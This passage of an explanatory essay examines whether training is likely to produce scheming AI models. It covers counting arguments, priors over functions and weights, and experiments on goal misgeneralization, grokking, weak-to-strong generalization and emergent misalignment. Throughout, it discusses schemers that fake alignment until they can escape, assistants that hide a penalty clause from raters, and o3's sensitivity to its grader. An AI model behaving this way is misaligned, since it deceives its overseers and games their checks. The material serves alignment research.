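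In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith defended giving weight to a count when there is little other evidence. Suppose all you know about Bob is that he ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would put a "hefty" probability on a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose you learn that last week Bob could have gone to any of 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses or one escape room, and that he played golf because he likes it best. Counting would have wrongly predicted a movie theater, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change your guess about the restaurant much.

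He treats overfitting in the same way. Someone who knew nothing about neural networks could reasonably have expected SGD to overfit, and the fact that it doesn't is evidence about which solutions it favors. To conclude that SGD avoids schemers, a critic has to name the property SGD favors and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but a simplicity bias may favor schemers. Consistency between training and later use doesn't clearly exclude them either, because a schemer pursues the same long-term goal in both.

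The restaurant example also depends on a choice of what to count. A uniform prior over restaurants gives a 91 percent chance of a Chinese meal, while a uniform prior over the three cuisines gives 33 percent. Carlsmith avoids choosing between these priors by using the word "hefty". The analogy understates the critics' evidence, since a taste for golf is little evidence about taste in food, whereas overfitting and scheming both concern how training extends a model's behavior beyond its training data. But that evidence doesn't show which goal SGD tends to produce among those that generalize well.

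Carlsmith challenges the critics to explain how people should reason without something like the principle of indifference. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and nothing else is known, nearly everyone would give each resident roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to be fair. Belrose and Pope offer no general rule for such cases. Their argument is stronger for SGD, because researchers can study how it makes its selection.

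### Whether a network has a goal to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. He argues that when one variable explains another, a uniform prior should apply only to the explanatory variable. If a model's goal explains its behavior, a uniform prior could apply to goals but not to input-output functions. Carlsmith's strict argument would then still work even though the argument about addition fails.

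Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, but they suspect that many people who worry about schemers implicitly hold it, so they also argue against the assumption that goals explain behavior, which they call goal realism. Goal realism fits a picture in which one part of a network holds its goal and a separate part pursues whatever that goal is. Their alternative, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations activate, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behavior.

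One of their arguments is that a separate slot for the goal would be inefficient. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to store information that is useless for its current goal, and networks trained as a whole for a single task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

They also doubt that a system must pursue an objective just because it contains one. In their example, a hospital's planning software asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the software considered more plans, it would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than ones that involve blackmailing the hospital's administrators. This is a good reason to doubt that a simple internal score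 produces cunning plans, but the software would still fail to do what the hospital wanted.

Belrose and Pope's last argument answers the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Either aim would make the frog snap at the same things and catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise inner aim to identify, and that evolution and SGD only have to produce the right behavior in situations the system is likely to meet.

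Avoiding talk of inner goals doesn't remove the problem of choosing among approval, reward and intended values, because these goals lead to different summaries of the ninety-page lease. If such leases never appeared in training, a reductionist still has to predict which summary the network will write. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is a major open question which patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

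Carlsmith thinks goals sometimes do explain behavior. For example, a person buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, and they have a mental representation of that goal. Belrose and Pope don't deny that people will be able to describe some AIs as having goals. They offered their criticism of goal realism as a fallback. For anyone who already rejects the principle of indifference, the strict counting argument fails even without that criticism.

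### What Belrose and Pope put in its place

Belrose and Pope reject counting arguments and estimate the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less. They base this partly on biases observed in trained networks. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They also favor functions that change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

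These are also claims about a prior, but researchers can test them. They are weaker for a model that writes out long reasoning, because writing gives it extra steps. Smoothness also depends on how the network represents a situation. "Act on the best opportunity for my long-term goal" may be a single smooth rule for a network that already tracks its opportunities.

Belrose and Pope also claim that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalizing the way people want, since otherwise nobody would pay for it. A commenter on the essay offered another explanation, that developers have learned roughly how networks generalize, and when a model does something unwanted, they guess what the data lacked, collect more and train again. The models that reach customers would then behave well partly because developers kept correcting them. But developers can only correct failures that somebody notices,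 so they would miss a summary that successfully hides the penalty clause.

### Counting programs and weights

Hubinger agreed with the critics that counting functions is a mistake, but denied that he had ever meant to do so. His main objection was that a proper count, which includes every program that implements a given function, doesn't predict overfitting. He gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. Many different programs draw the same line, and anyone can make more by adding meaningless comments to the shortest one. The faulty argument that a learner will memorize the points leaves out these programs. It counts only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorize the points, because a program that memorizes them can do anything elsewhere.

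Hubinger's formal version of the counting argument imagines a computer that reads a program one bit at a time from an endless tape, on which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs are more probable. Belrose objected that a prior with such a strong preference for short programs makes a substantive assumption about what is likely and is not indifferent. Hubinger replied that the preference follows from giving each bit equal chances.

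To apply this to schemers, he assumed that a model divides into parts, one of which is its objective. He usually argues that the simplest objective leading to deception is shorter than the simplest one leading to alignment. To isolate the effect of counting, he assumed the opposite. Schemers can still be more probable, because many objectives lead to scheming and their probabilities add up:

P(schemer) / P(aligned) = Σ 2^(−K(g)) / 2^(−K(a))

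Here a is the aligned objective, the sum runs over every objective g that leads to scheming, and K is length in bits. Suppose the aligned objective takes 20 bits and there are 1,024 scheming objectives of 28 bits each. Each scheming objective is 1/256 as probable as the aligned one, but together they are 4 times as probable.

A commenter noted that this example allows only one objective that performs well without scheming. A world model might contain many quantities that track reward almost perfectly, and a model that pursued any of them would score well too. Hubinger agreed and said he had chosen the simplest possible formulation to show that a counting argument can be sound and still predict generalization. If the example had sixteen 20-bit alternatives instead of one, together they would be 4 times as probable as the schemers.

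He was also happy in principle to count weight settings, but thought nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, considered this admission decisive. In a March 2024 memo, he argued that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, allowing for the many weight settings that compute the same function, and that nobody had done so. He thought counting programs was even less relevant than counting functions, which at least concerns neural networks.

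Turner also questioned whether Hubinger's published argument had been about weights. In his talk, Hubinger had said there was essentially one model like Jesus, more like Martin Luther, since a model can point to the Bible in many equivalent ways, and most like Pascal, who can care about anything. Counting weight settings would never give just one, because swapping neurons produces many versions of the same model. When an audience member asked what he meant by "model space", Hubinger said he meant either the weights or the functions, and that they matched almost one-to-one. In the experiments with random networks, some functions had vastly more weight settings than others, so the difference is important. Hubinger said he had been simplifying for a talk.

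Belrose accepts that the distribution of initial weights is the right one to use, but she doesn't call the result a counting argument because it relies on the actual distribution, not on indifference. She also objects that deep learning doesn't search over programs of different lengths. That objection applies to Hubinger's tape argument but not to a count of weights.

Turner limits his conclusion to networks that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback, and he excludes cases where developers deliberately train an AI to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25 percent assumes training on long, varied, real-world tasks, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

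### Why a shorter description leaves more bits free

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. For example, the string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that contains only the shorter string, then reads whatever is next in memory, gets a random goal. This program is simple because it is short, and it also covers a huge number of possible goals, while the longer string covers only one. Carlsmith had likewise noted that people sometimes present the strict counting argument as part of an argument about simplicity.

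A 12-bit memory shows why the two descriptions agree. It has 2¹² = 4,096 possible contents, all equally likely. As with the 100-bit network in the first section, the number of possible contents that match a specification is 2 to the power of the number of bits it leaves free. The lengths below are invented, and both rows in the first pair fit the same training points.

| What the memory specifies | Bits fixed | Bits free | Possible contents | Different functions |
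|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the straight line | 5 | 7 | 128 | 1 |
| Memorize the points, then answer arbitrarily | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Be helpful | 8 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Scheme for whatever goal the free bits name | 3 | 9 | 512 | 512 |

Functions that memorize outnumber the line 8 to 1, but memory contents that draw the line outnumber those that memorize 16 to 1. This is because the line leaves seven bits free, and all 128 ways of setting them draw the same line. The difference in length gives the same odds, since 4 bits is a factor of 2⁴ = 16. Counting memory contents instead of functions lets Hubinger and Byrnes accept that networks generalize and still use a counting argument for schemers. In the table, the schemer is 5 bits shorter than the helpful model, so it has 32 times as many possible contents.

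The doubtful figure is the 3 bits for scheming. If a schemer needs 6 more bits for its extra planning, it fixes 9 bits and covers only 8 contents, half as many as the helpful model. It also covers 8 if the planning takes no extra bits but a model would scheme for only one in 64 random goals, because 512 ÷ 64 = 8. A restriction that one in 64 candidates meets is equivalent to 6 bits of description.

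Byrnes would leave the planning bits out of the count because the discussion concerns a powerful AI. He takes such an AI's ability to plan and deceive as given, and an honest model of the same kind would have it too. He agrees that counting is evidence against such abilities arising at all, and that if other reasons rule out scheming, counting is negligible evidence of danger. He also accepts that a speed prior counts against deception, though perhaps only infinitesimally.

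### What counting adds once options have weights

A commenter on the essay accepted most of this but questioned the need for counting. The inference "most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose" works because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess close to 0.6 is very probably right. Similarly, if simpler goals are more probable, the number of complicated ones matters little. Calling every correct probability calculation a "counting argument" causes confusion.

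Defenders of counting arguments replied that one can count possible goals of unequal probability by weighting each by its probability. They claim that under every reasonable prior, most of the probability lies on goals that differ from human values.

The commenter tested the counting argument on a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of toward the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge of its training levels. Langosco and colleagues found in 2023 that putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would have fit those episodes without making the agent seek coins elsewhere. Counting rules alone would lead us to expect the agent to learn one of these, but it learned the intended rule, which is presumably simpler.

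The commenter is right that a count provides no evidence beyond the weights. Adding up the weights in each group still matters, because comparing only each group's shortest member can give the wrong answer, as the example with 1,024 scheming objectives shows. The two sides could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about schemers, because neither has measured the weights. The coin result comes from a case where a little extra data separated the candidates, so it shows less about goals that continue to earn the same reward.

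### Approval, reward and intended values

The strict argument compares schemers with all other models. Approval-seeking, reward-seeking and intended-value models are all in the second group, so even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show which of the three is most likely when training doesn't produce a schemer.

A uniform prior over approval-seeking, reward-seeking and intended-value goals gives each a probability of one third only if each counts as one goal. Someone could instead count approval from each of 40 raters as a separate goal, along with five versions of reward, such as the number in the computer or the output of the test script, and one version of the designers' intention. Approval-seeking would then account for 40 of the 46 goals and have a probability of 87 percent. Someone else could list 200 interpretations of what the designers meant, making intended values the most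 probable. The principle of indifference doesn't determine which list is right.

Counting functions is no better. If 20 unseen leases each contain a clause that the raters would miss, the intended-value assistant reports all 20 clauses and the approval-seeking assistant omits all 20, but these are only two of the 2²⁰ possible patterns. A uniform prior over functions therefore gives each assistant about one chance in a million and puts almost all the probability on patterns that match no recognizable goal.

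When we count over weights, the assumed length of each goal, meaning the number of bits it fixes, determines the result. In the 12-bit memory, if reward-seeking fixes 6 bits, approval-seeking 7 and the intended-value goal 8, they cover 64, 32 and 16 contents, so reward-seeking comes first. If the network already has a compact concept of what its designers meant, and the intended-value goal fixes only 5 bits, that goal covers 128 contents and comes first.

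Turner's memo challenges one common reason for giving reward-seeking a higher prior. He argues that reward in modern reinforcement learning is a number that controls how strongly each action changes the model's weights, and that calling it "reward" makes people assume the trained model will want it. He considers the human brain the best evidence for the opposing view, because people seem to learn partly by reinforcement and often care about things closely tied to their own reward signals. Højmark and colleagues later found that o3 is sensitive to graders, which makes it harder to dismiss reward-seeking on the grounds that the name is misleading.

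Byrnes's example of the unfilled slot also works differently for these three goals. A schemer can leave its goal unspecified because nearly any goal would lead it to perform well. An assistant that pursues its goal directly can leave unspecified only the details that training never tests, because a random goal would lower its score. Suppose eight raters always give the same marks. An approval-seeking goal then doesn't have to specify which rater to please, and those 3 free bits make approval-seeking eight times as probable as it would be if it had to name one. If the raters start to disagree and the developer scores each answer by one particular rater's marks, the assistant has to learn whose approval counts, and the advantage disappears. The intended-value goal gains in the same way from every detail of the designers' intentions that training never tests, but different settings of those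 details would lead to different behavior after training.

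## Experiments in which training leaves two goals tied

Researchers can test claims about priors by training networks on data that fit two rules equally well, then checking which rule the networks follow where the rules disagree. The result helps decide between priors only if the rules tied in training and the priors rank them differently. Experiments on small networks often produce an exact tie but rarely distinguish between the priors, and experiments on language models have seldom done either.

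### The coin at the end of the level

The coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

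In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. It did only 3.63 percent better than a baseline agent that moved and jumped rightward at random. That difference may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Priors based on description length, volume and speed would probably all have favored going right. An agent that goes right doesn't need to recognize the coin, so its rule is shorter, leaves more weights free and takes less computation. The experiment therefore can't distinguish these priors.

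The repair described earlier needed random coin positions in only 2 percent of the training levels. Judging by the baseline in the replication, an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in more than half of such levels, so going right would have lost reward on less than 1 percent of all levels. That loss was enough to outweigh the advantage of going right. In another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level.

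The wrong rule was harder to remove in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. This could reflect a strong prior, or a habit that the agents learned early and that training was slow to correct.

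In another maze, training left color and shape exactly tied. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. A penalty on circuit size or depth would plausibly have predicted this, because a network can read color from a single pixel but has to compare several to recognize a shape. Langosco and colleagues didn't measure how much computation either rule requires.

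They also found that one agent could learn two different rules. Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. When they made the end wall permeable, agents that reached it kept going in all 114 cases, although the critic gave its highest estimates for positions at the wall. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward. A prior over single goals would have to account for both rules.

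### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

These game-playing agents all learned the same kind of rule, but in some arithmetic experiments what a network learns depends on the amount of training data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Such a network can answer every training problem correctly by either memorizing the problems or learning a general method, but only the general method works on new problems.

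Varma and colleagues use "circuit" loosely for the mechanism inside a network that produces its answers, not for an arrangement of logic gates. They argue that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, decides which circuit wins:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

Here the parameter norm ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already answers every problem correctly can still reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it reaches a given confidence with small weights, and training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit.

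A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional training problem, while a general one does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a squared norm of 1,000 and the memorizing circuit needs 0.6 per problem. With 1,000 problems, the memorizing circuit needs 600, so training favors it. With 5,000, it needs 3,000, so training favors the general circuit. The two tie at about 1,667 problems, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

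The two kinds of circuit were measured separately. Networks trained on random labels could only memorize, and they needed larger weights to reach a given confidence as the dataset grew. Networks that used the general method needed weights of the same size however large the dataset was.

The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported, in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorizing if it then trains on a small enough subset of the same problems. This happened, and accuracy on new problems fell sharply at a dataset size that didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The researchers also trained 200 networks on slightly more data than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with middling accuracy on new problems, apparently because neither circuit dominated.

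This is one of the few cases in which researchers measured a preference and used it to predict which solution training would produce. Weight decay acts like a bell-curve prior centered on zero, which makes solutions with small weights more probable. A description-length prior would also produce the same crossover, though, because a table of answers gets longer as the data grows, while a rule does not. A solution's volume depends on both the size of its weights and the number of weight settings that produce it.

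If the result carries over to goals, an honest assistant with a separate exception for each of its raters' blind spots would resemble the memorizing circuit, and a larger and more varied set of flawed ratings would favor approval-seeking. Varma and colleagues warn that realistic tasks involve many circuits, not two distinct groups. Networks can also switch to a general method without weight decay, so the explanation is incomplete. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) have since proposed that symmetries in the task are the main cause. They propose that a network first memorizes, then acquires the task's symmetries and starts to generalize, and only then arranges its internal representations into a neat geometric form.

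### Exact ties between two general rules

Memorizing gives no sensible answers to new problems, but approval-seeking and intended-value goals both do, so a closer comparison needs two general rules. Researchers built one from multiplication tables for groups, which are mathematical systems with a single operation for combining elements. They chose pairs of different tables over the same elements and trained networks only on the entries where the tables agreed, so any network that learned these entries fit both tables equally well.

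With one pair of tables, which agreed on 55 percent of entries, about 90 of 100 networks learned neither table in full, six learned one and four learned the other. With a smaller pair and 10,000 networks, 93 percent learned neither, 6.5 percent learned one and 0.5 percent learned the other. Those 13 to 1 odds amount to a preference of about 3.7 bits. Networks that learned the favored table tended to have smaller weights and a lower learning coefficient, as priors based on weight size and volume would predict. But both measures were also correlated with the training loss, so the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered.

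When the researchers continued training networks that had already learned one complete table, using only the shared entries, about 7 percent lost part of the table while still answering every shared entry correctly. An assistant that learns the intended goal first could lose it in the same way during later training that doesn't distinguish that goal from others.

A network's architecture can also affect which rule it learns. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes networks trained to classify strings of parentheses on data that fit two rules. Under one rule, a string must have as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the other, the parentheses must nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule. Transformers, the kind behind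 current language models, learned different rules depending on their settings and random starting points.

Counting takes a shorter program than checking nesting in most programming languages, because a nesting check must also ensure that no parenthesis closes before it opens. A description-length prior based on such a language would therefore not have predicted the LSTMs' choice. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that independently trained models with perfect accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data still clustered around distinct systematic rules on data of a different kind.

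### Reward models that prefer a familiar voice

Approval and intention are harder to separate in language models because several rules may predict human ratings almost equally well. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models, networks that judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. They created 69 pairs of training and test sets and mostly used versions of LLaMA, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed.

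The reward models often generalized well. After training on Python programming problems, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA judged answers about American history with 84 percent accuracy. But the models often failed tests that the researchers wrote to separate instruction-following from related behavior. In one test, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks, says not to answer in all capital letters, and mentions that an answer in all capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer in all capitals.

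Clymer and colleagues call this test "reward_seeking", but it doesn't show a reward-seeking goal in the sense used here, because the model isn't trying to raise its own training reward. It prefers the response that a person tempted by $100 might write, which is closer to predicting people than to following the instruction.

Across the 69 pairs, the trained model was right 66 percent of the time on average, but it agreed 70 percent of the time with a rule that chose whichever response was more predictable to an untrained LLaMA. That rule had been right on only 67 to 78 percent of the training examples, so it didn't tie with instruction-following. The researchers found only weak evidence that the models had learned predictability itself as a shortcut. They suggest that models may instead pick up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner.

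A prior centered on the pretrained weights would have predicted this, since it favors goals that require little change to a network trained on human writing. The experiment doesn't establish an exact tie, because Clymer and colleagues didn't measure how well an "agreeable person" rule fit the training comparisons. They also tested ways to make models use their internal concept of instruction-following or truth. The best of these did no better than chance, or close to it, on 6 of 15 difficult tests.

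### Copying a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller models. The small supervisor stands in for a human rater who makes mistakes. The larger student can copy the supervisor, mistakes included, or answer correctly when the supervisor is wrong. The researchers measured the outcome as

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

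where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that is right 62 percent of the time has recovered a tenth of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10 percent. This task has limited relevance here because its correct labels were human preferences. It tests whether a student can predict those preferences better than its supervisor does, not whether it follows an intended standard that people misjudge.

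The two rules did not tie here, because copying fits the supervisor's labels better than answering correctly. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data a student should copy its supervisor perfectly and do no better than it. With limited data, students did better than their supervisors, so something other than fit favored the right answers. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Similarly, in the earlier invented example, human values were the most probable goal only over a limited range of ratings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives error bounds which also imply that a strong model should not be trained so long that it overfits a weak supervisor.

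Surprisingly, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. A prior centered on the pretrained weights could explain this if large models already have a clear concept of the right answer but not a model of a smaller network's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small network's, because future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

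The researchers also added a loss term that rewarded a student for being confident in its own answers when they differed from the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. A developer can therefore change which rule the student learns without changing the labels, at least when the student already has the ability to answer correctly.

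### Easy questions and hard ones

Another way to avoid rewarding mistakes is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably, as in the vault example. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using open models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared how well models answered hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions and with no extra training. Training on easy questions usually gave 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that training on hard questions gave.

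The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade questions gave 74 percent of the improvement, but training on third-grade questions gave only 57 percent. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model did worse on mathematics when it trained only on easy problems and was tested on hard ones, or the reverse, than when it trained on both.

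These models did not answer college questions as a third-grader would, so they were probably not simulating the people who typically answer third-grade questions. But a model that simulated an expert would give the same correct answers as one that reported what it knew. Hase and colleagues could use only questions that people had answered reliably, so they could not test cases like the vault, where no expert knows the answer. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

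### Newer studies of language models

Experiments on Alibaba's Qwen language models come closer to a tie. Researchers chose training prompts on which the model already behaved as they wanted more than 95 percent of the time, so further training put little pressure on it to change. In one experiment, each prompt told the model to answer in the language specified by a tag, which was always English. "Obey the tag" and "always answer in English" therefore fit the training data almost equally well. After training on another model's answers to these prompts, the model often answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish.

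Small changes reversed the result. The model kept obeying the tag if it was trained on Spanish and tested on English, or if the training tags varied among English, French and German. After training on prompts that asked it to mention plants, it mentioned plants even when asked for animals, but this didn't happen with elephants and cats.

The researchers considered whether the model tends to adopt shorter or faster rules. Ignoring the tag saves work when every tag is the same but not when tags vary, which fits this tendency. The tendency doesn't explain the difference between plants and elephants, and the researchers doubt that any short general theory would. Some changes also occurred when the model trained on its own earlier answers. A better fit can't explain those changes, because the original behavior already fit those answers as well as possible.

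In other studies, researchers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and it then behaves badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad rule about behaving badly, although the broad misbehavior alone doesn't show that the two rules fit equally well. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a post on LessWrong, describes similar effects from other narrow datasets and concludes that the resulting behavior can be hard to predict from the data.

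Recent results differ on how regular these effects are. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, for a given pair of domains, the rate of bad behavior in the new domain followed nearly the same line against the rate in the training domain across model families, sizes and common training settings, once both rates were put on a suitable scale. When only the last three layers were updated, the model could learn the narrow behavior without spreading it to the new domain. The line depends on the pair of domains, so it has to be measured for each pair before it can be used for prediction. The layer result shows that the choice of which weights to update affects which rule the model learns.

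In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. They conjecture that the internal representations that support this kind of generalization can suddenly break or recover. If so, a prior measured at one point in pretraining may not hold a little later.

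OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether the documents a model is trained on early can influence its later behavior. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AI systems that behave badly. This made the model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Documents about well-behaved systems didn't improve its results on more realistic tests. Later training mattered more than the documents for this model, but the experiment doesn't show whether better fit or some other bias of that training removed the effect.

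The clearest evidence of reward-seeking is still the study by Højmark and colleagues, in which o3 grew more sensitive to its grader during reinforcement learning. The study doesn't measure how much reward a model with an intended-value goal would have earned on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that reward-seeking prevailed when the two goals earned equal reward.

### What a decisive test needs

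Researchers testing approval-seeking, reward-seeking and intended-value goals would first need to check that the goals fit the training data equally well. They could train a separate reference model for each goal, using the leases and coding tasks proposed earlier for counting weight settings. They could then compare how well the models predict each item in the main training set and remove the items on which they differ. Equal accuracy is not enough, since training favored one of the two circuits that Varma and colleagues studied even though both answered every training problem correctly. The researchers would also need to check the total difference in fit, since tiny average differences add up over a large dataset.

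The researchers would also have to measure each goal's volume or description length independently of which goal training produces. In the multiplication-table experiment, weight size and the learning coefficient both pointed to the same table, so the result couldn't distinguish between them. A better test would use goals that the priors rank differently, for example one with a short description but few implementations and another with a longer description but many implementations.

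To test for a preference for speed, researchers would vary the computing budget, for example by limiting the model to 200, 2,000 or 20,000 reasoning tokens. A limit is better than a penalty on each token, because a penalty changes the reward and breaks the tie between the goals. But every limit has to leave enough tokens for the model to score equally well whichever goal it has.

The priors predict different responses to these changes. The table assumes that the goals stay tied and that nothing else changes.

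| Change | Description length | Volume | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many tied examples | No change in odds | Odds move toward the goal with the lower learning coefficient | No change in odds |
| Smaller reasoning budget | No change in odds | No change in odds | Odds move toward the goal that needs fewer steps |
| More separate ways to implement one goal, all longer than the shortest | No change if only the shortest counts | Odds move toward that goal | No change unless the new ways are faster |

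Before training, researchers would need to publish how often they expect each goal to appear. They would then train many copies from the same starting weights with different random seeds. Suppose they predict odds of 2 to 1 between two goals and train 200 copies that all learn one or the other. About 133 copies should learn the favored goal, compared with 100 if the prior has no effect, and chance would usually move either figure by about 7. With 200 copies, researchers couldn't distinguish odds of 1,000 to 1 from odds of a million to 1, so the test works best for goals that the measured prior separates by only a few bits. They should also predict how many copies will learn none of the goals, since more than 90 percent of the networks in the larger multiplication-table experiment learned neither table.

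Experiments could reasonably start with small models. Clymer and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter reward model's pattern of successes and failures closely matched that of a 30-billion-parameter one, with a correlation of 0.95. For a 3-billion-parameter model from a related family, the correlation was 0.74. These models differed in size by at most about a factor of ten, so a prediction that held for them would still need to be tested on a much larger model.
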